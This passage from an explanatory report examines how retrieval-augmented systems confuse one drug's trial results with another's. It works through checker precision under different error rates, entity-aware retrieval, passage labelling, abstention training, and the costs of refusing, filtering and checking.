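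This weighting is useful when reviewers don't read every answer. Suppose a check flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers read 40 of the flagged answers and 90 of the other 900. Each flagged answer they read counts as 2.5 answers, and each unflagged one counts as 10. If they confirm 38 of the 40 flagged answers as errors and find one missed error among the 90, unweighted recall is 38 out of 39, or 97%. Weighted recall is 95 out of 105, or 90%, because the missed error counts as ten. Precision is 95% either way, since it depends only on the flagged answers.

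The result also depends on how common the error is. Let p be the share of answers with the error, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that the check flags. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If half the answers in the test contained the error, a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The table applies that rate to 1,000 answers from collections where the error is less common.

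| Share of answers with the error | Errors flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 494 | 15 | 97% |
| 13.6% | 134 | 26 | 84% |
| 7.8% | 77 | 28 | 73% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 25% |

At the deployed system's rate of 7.8%, more than a quarter of the flags would be false alarms, even though the check hasn't changed. At 1%, which might be typical of well-known drugs, three out of four flags would be false alarms.

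The weighting may already correct for this, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the reviewers' sample came from the deployed system or the benchmark. If it came from the deployed system, the weights restore that system's mix of answers, so the 97.0% precision applies as it stands and the false-alarm rate would be about 0.26%. If it came from the benchmark, the weights restore the benchmark's mix, where errors were probably much more common, and precision in the deployed system would be lower.

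Under the usual form of this weighting, each missed error counts as at least one answer, so a recall of 98.7% requires at least 74 answers with the error. With one answer per pair, the deployed system's 740 drug–disease pairs would contain only about 58 such answers. The sample therefore probably came from a larger set, which could be the benchmark, the deployed system with several answers per pair, or a mixture of the two. So the 73% is a real possibility, but this doesn't establish it.

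The false-alarm rate would also matter if Caruzzo and colleagues used the check to measure the 7.8%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, the check would flag 7.8% of answers from a system whose true error rate was about 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.26%, the true error rate would be close to 7.7%.

### Changing what the model reads

Besides checking answers after the model has written them, an operator can try to prevent the error by discarding retrieved documents that report results only for other drugs. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the entity-specific clinical evidence, only confabulations remained, so an operator who filters documents would still need a faithfulness check.

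That experiment doesn't measure how well a filter would work in practice. A real filter has to identify which drug each result concerns, and it will sometimes discard evidence on X or keep evidence on Y. A trial that compares the two drugs is especially hard to filter, because discarding the whole document would lose the result for X.

Entity-aware retrieval applies the restriction earlier, during the search. Wu and colleagues tested it on information about 274 vehicle brands. Their system, MES-RAG, works as follows:

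1. Before taking questions, it divides the collection into a separate store for each entity.
2. GPT-4o identifies the entity in the question, using earlier turns of the conversation if necessary, and rewrites the question more concisely.
3. The system searches only that entity's store. If the question names several entities, it searches each store separately and combines the results.
4. If any named entity is missing from the collection, the system declines and tells the user which one.

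Searching the separate stores put the right document first for 97% of the questions, compared with 39% when searching the whole collection. Accuracy on 2,400 text questions rose from 0.58 to 0.83 with a plain RAG system, and by 0.12 to 0.14 with four more elaborate systems. GPT-4o graded the answers and gave half a point for partly correct ones.

Wu and colleagues designed the system to prevent confusion between similar entities, but they didn't count how many of the wrong answers came from it. For example, when asked for a car's wheelbase, one system gave 2,980 mm without the separate stores and the correct 2,915 mm with them. The wrong figure may have belonged to another car, or the system may have made it up. The search almost always found the right document, but the model still made mistakes, with an accuracy of 0.83.

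The doctor's question is harder than most questions about cars. The store for X would contain a paper on how X acts, so the rule for declining when X is missing from the collection wouldn't apply. The model would receive that paper but no trial, much as in the experiment that ended in confabulation. To prevent this, the system would have to check whether the store contains the kind of fact needed to answer the question. The rule could also be too strict. If the doctor asked how X compares with Y and the collection had nothing on X, the system would decline without giving her the information it has on Y.

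A less drastic remedy is to keep the trials of Y and label each passage with its subject, for example "Results for patients who took Y; nobody in this trial took X". This could help when a passage mentions only "the study drug". If the operator adds the label before computing the embeddings, the label may also give the drug's name more weight in the search.

A model can ignore labels, though. The planted pages in *Lazy Grounding* stated that their staff figure was for 2023, but agents still used it to answer a question about 2024. None of the studies discussed here measures how much labels reduce entity confusion. A tester could measure this by running cell J with and without labels, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

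### Changing how the model responds

Amiraz and colleagues found that training on distracting passages improved accuracy on general questions, but they didn't count cases of entity confusion. To prepare a model for the doctor's question, developers could train it on prompts like cell J, where the target response states that the documents contain no trial of X. They would also have to include examples like cell E, which has a trial of X among the trials of Y, or the model might learn to decline whenever Y appears.

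Developers can also instruct a model to abstain when the evidence is missing, which takes little effort to try, but the effect varies greatly between systems. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's system still answered 22% of the questions that the documents didn't cover when instructed to decline, while Google's answered 98%. That test didn't count entity confusion either, and a general instruction may not help if the model mistakes a passage about another entity for the evidence. A more specific instruction would be to name the drug that the patients took before reporting any result.

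Training can also teach a model directly to abstain. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes GopherCite, an early system trained to quote the text that supports each answer and to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. A quotation could expose entity confusion if it had to include the drug's name. A quotation such as "62% of patients responded" would not be enough, because the same words could come from a trial of either drug.

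### The costs of being careful

Abstaining prevents a wrong answer but can also withhold useful information. Suppose X is a new non-selective beta blocker, a type of heart drug, and a doctor asks whether a patient with asthma can take it. Propranolol, an older drug of this type, can narrow the airways in people with asthma. If the collection has evidence on propranolol but none on X, a system that only refuses to answer would leave out a warning that probably applies to X. The doctor might take "no evidence found" to mean no known risk.

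A better answer would state that the documents contain no study of X in asthma, report the risk with propranolol, and explain that X acts similarly. For the original question, the system could report that 62% of patients responded to Y and say that this is not an estimate for X. Both answers use evidence about a related drug without confusing it with X.

Strict filtering can remove useful evidence, which the model then can't mention. Where evidence about a drug's class matters, as it often does for side effects, it seems better to keep documents about related drugs, label them, and check the finished answer. Filtering makes more sense for questions about response rates.

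Withholding every flagged answer would also block some sound ones. With the 3% false-alarm rate, the system would block 28 sound answers for every 77 wrong ones if its error rate were 7.8%, and about three sound answers for each wrong one if its error rate were 1%. Having a person review flagged answers avoids this loss, but at the higher error rate the reviewer would have to read 105 of every 1,000 answers.

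Missing synonyms cause more false alarms. RAG-X expands medical abbreviations such as "AAA" for abdominal aortic aneurysm before it compares texts, but a check on drugs also needs brand names and development codes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAGChecker matches names by their spelling and doesn't convert them to standard medical concepts. If the check does have a precision of 97.0% at an error rate of 7.8%, and a new batch of documents then uses unfamiliar names for the right drug in 2% of the sound answers, there would be about 18 more false alarms per 1,000 answers and precision would fall to about 79%. In a filter, the same missing names would remove the evidence on X altogether.

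Each check also takes extra computation. An answer with five claims needs one step to extract them and up to five comparisons, and more if the program has to search the full papers for the drug's name. Some systems correct an answer after checking it, which *RAGSmith* calls a "research-then-edit" loop. For the doctor, the loop might replace "62% responded to X" with "62% responded to Y in a trial that didn't test X", but the system would then have to check the new sentence too.

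Smaller models are less expensive but may miss more errors. Ji and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts to avoid calling it for every answer. Together, these models matched GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.0% for "neutral" and only 52.8% for "entail". If precision and recall were equal, nearly half of their "entail" verdicts would disagree with GPT-4.1. A wrong "entail" verdict lets entity confusion go undetected.

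GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect standard. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 96.2% of the time on questions drawn from biomedical abstracts, but only 32.1% of the time on health questions posted on Reddit. Operators would therefore need to test a checker on the kind of questions their users ask.

Running the check only on recently approved drugs could save much of the computation. If these drugs made up 40% of the questions and had an error rate of 13.6%, compared with 7.8% overall, they would account for about 70% of the errors. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, precision would be 84%, compared with 73% when checking every answer. The other 30% of the errors would go unchecked, so this would be a poor choice for a system meant to be equally reliable for every drug.
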